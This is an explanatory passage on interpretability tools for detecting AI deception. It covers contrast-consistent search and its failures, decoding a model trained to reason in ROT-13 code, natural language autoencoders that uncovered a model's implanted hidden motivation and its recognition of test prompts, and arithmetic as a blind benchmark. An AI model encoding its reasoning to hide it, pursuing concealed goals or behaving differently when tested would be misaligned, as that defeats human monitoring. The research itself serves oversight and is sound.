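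These tests are harder to apply to deception. Two deceptive replies also differ in topic, grammar and tone, so swapping their activations will change the text for many reasons. The researcher has to choose which part of the behaviour the list should explain, such as whether the reply is false, and needs a reliable way to judge it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists incompleteness as one of the whole field's open problems.

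### Looking for truth without labels

*Unsupervised elicitation* tries to get accurate judgements from a model without telling it which answers are right. One of its best-known methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe on pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word. An example is "547 + 285 = 832. Is this correct?", followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". If the probe gives these the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, training minimises

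[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. The method does not require the correct sum, 832, because it relies only on the fact that a statement and its denial cannot both be true.

Many other properties have the same form. If the prompt mentions that a character, Alice, accepts the answer, then "Alice would say yes" and "Alice would say no" are also opposites, and a probe for Alice's opinion can reduce the formula to zero. So can a probe that labels every true statement false.

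In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and related methods on data with such complications. They also tested *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which a probe is trained on labelled easy examples and then tested on harder ones. The easy examples were comparisons of two numbers. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

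They first added distracting features to solutions of school maths problems. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On politicians' statements, almost every method tracked political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was a question about factual accuracy.

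Rare cases were also hard to detect. The researchers tested whether the methods could rank malicious computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. No method that used these examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use them, scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

The methods also gave overconfident scores on questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the maths. A method whose scores varied equally on both would get 50%, and none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60%. Combining several probes, or adding the easy labelled examples to CCS, helped only in some cases.

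Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct answers. They warn that in real use, where nobody has those answers, a failure could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

### Decoding reasoning that a model writes in code

Hidden reasoning is easier to recover if its vocabulary is familiar. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, while its final answers stayed in English. ROT-13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf".

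The test consisted of 50 questions with known intermediate steps. To name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, for example, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. Fang and Marks decoded the reasoning as follows:

1. Convert the activations of an intermediate layer directly into scores for possible next words, a technique called the *logit lens*.
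2. Take the top word at each position and drop repetitions.
3. Have a small language model turn the resulting list into readable English.
4. Have a larger model compare the result with the true reasoning, which ROT-13 makes easy to recover.

The English words were clearest around layer 58, and transcripts from that layer scored much better than those from layer 40. Keeping only the high-scoring words improved the transcripts further.

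The decoding steps use no labels, but Fang and Marks chose layer 58 partly by checking the results against the true text, which would not be possible with an unknown code. The model had also learned to reason in English before its short training in ROT-13, so its intermediate layers may have kept working in English. Fang and Marks point out that a code that develops during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English so neatly.

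### Translating activations into text

Newer tools describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoder* consists of two copies of the model under study. One receives an activation and writes an explanation of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the two copies together by rewarding accurate reconstruction. The method resembles rebuilding activations from labels, except that the explanation can use any words, and training determines which.

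Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example of planning. The text for an activation early in a couplet showed that Claude Opus 4.6 was going to end the rhyme with "rabbit". The explanations also suggested that Claude recognised 26% of a set of coding problems as tests, compared with under 1% of conversations with real users.

Unlike these percentages, the results of one experiment could be checked against a known answer. Researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated investigators that could use the autoencoder, but not the data that had instilled the motivation, identified it in 12–15% of attempts. Investigators with other tools succeeded in under 3%.

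Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong. According to one explanation, a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but the phrase was not there. Readers can catch such a mistake by looking at the text, but they have no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

Good reconstruction does not solve this problem. Suppose the explanation of an activation is "the model is adding 547 and 285". The second copy of the model can add too, so it may be able to recompute everything in the activation, including any carry, from those two numbers. The explanation could then score highly without mentioning the carry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their training does not directly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their main examples with independent methods.

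Another concern is that translation tools mostly repeat associations from their training texts. To investigate this, *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders and an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations, with a method that needs no training. The method stored 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, each with its surrounding text. A language model then looked up the stored activations closest to a new one, proposed a concept they shared, removed that concept's direction, and searched again.

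This agent covered 1.9 times as many of the main concepts in a passage as one of the trained tools and 1.6 times as many as the other. This result fairly challenges claims that trained tools reveal something new. However, most of the tests concerned what a passage was about, which searching for similar texts should be good at finding. The tests did not involve finding an intermediate result of a calculation or include natural language autoencoders.

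A simpler family of tools uses one linear map per layer to turn activations into words. In preliminary work, one such tool, the J++ lens, showed intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains why Anthropic wants better ways to read activations. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work, and now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

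### Arithmetic as a blind test

Arithmetic could help to measure how reliable these tools are. Researchers would run a discovery tool on a network that calculates, keep the labels hidden, and reveal them only for scoring. The comparison of learned factors with expected quantities in the divisibility study was a small test of this kind, and evenness was the only step the method clearly recovered. A stricter version might work like this:

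1. Choose networks in which interventions have already established some of the variables, such as the resolved carry in small addition networks or the sum in Llama 3.1 8B.
2. Fix the layer, the settings and the number of variables before anyone sees a score.
3. Have the tool name its variables and predict the result of particular swaps.
4. Reveal the labels, and count the variables it found, missed and invented.
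5. Repeat the test on untrained networks and on networks that use another method.

The answer key has to describe the method the network uses, which may differ from the one taught in school. For a modular-addition network, a tool should be marked right for reporting angles and wrong for reporting carries, even though carries sound more plausible. Tools based on language models are at serious risk of this error because they have learned the textbook explanation and could repeat it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when researchers asked how it had added. Testing the tools on networks with unusual methods, or on problems that use arbitrary symbols for digits, would expose the error.

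A natural language autoencoder consists of copies of the model it explains, so a two-layer network that can only add could not write the explanations. Researchers would have to test such tools on large language models, where they know less about which variables the model computes. Llama's sum is a good target for a test, but its carry is not, because nobody has established that Llama has one.

The main objection is that success with arithmetic might not carry over to deception. Arithmetic variables take a few exact values and matter in almost every problem, while a deceptive intention might be vague, rare and mixed up with the topic of the conversation. Canavan and colleagues think that testing only on standard benchmarks, including school maths problems, probably makes elicitation methods look better than they are.

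Researchers could address part of the objection by making carries as rare in the test as malicious commands, or by adding a feature that is more prominent than the carry but irrelevant to the answer. They could also mix in prompts that involve no calculation and check that the tool does not report a carry there. If a tool fails under these conditions, its reports about deception deserve less trust, because it has missed a simple variable that was certainly present. Success would justify trying it on harder cases, but would not show that it works on them.

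Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, now argues in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for choosing tasks that can be tested on today's models and that stand in for important safety problems. One such task is the search for Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden motivation. This task is closer to deception than finding a carry is, but researchers can check the result only against what they trained the model to do, not against the internal variables that produce the behaviour. Arithmetic can supply such variables, so the two kinds of test check different things. Researchers can't use either kind to score a tool on a variable that nobody has identified.
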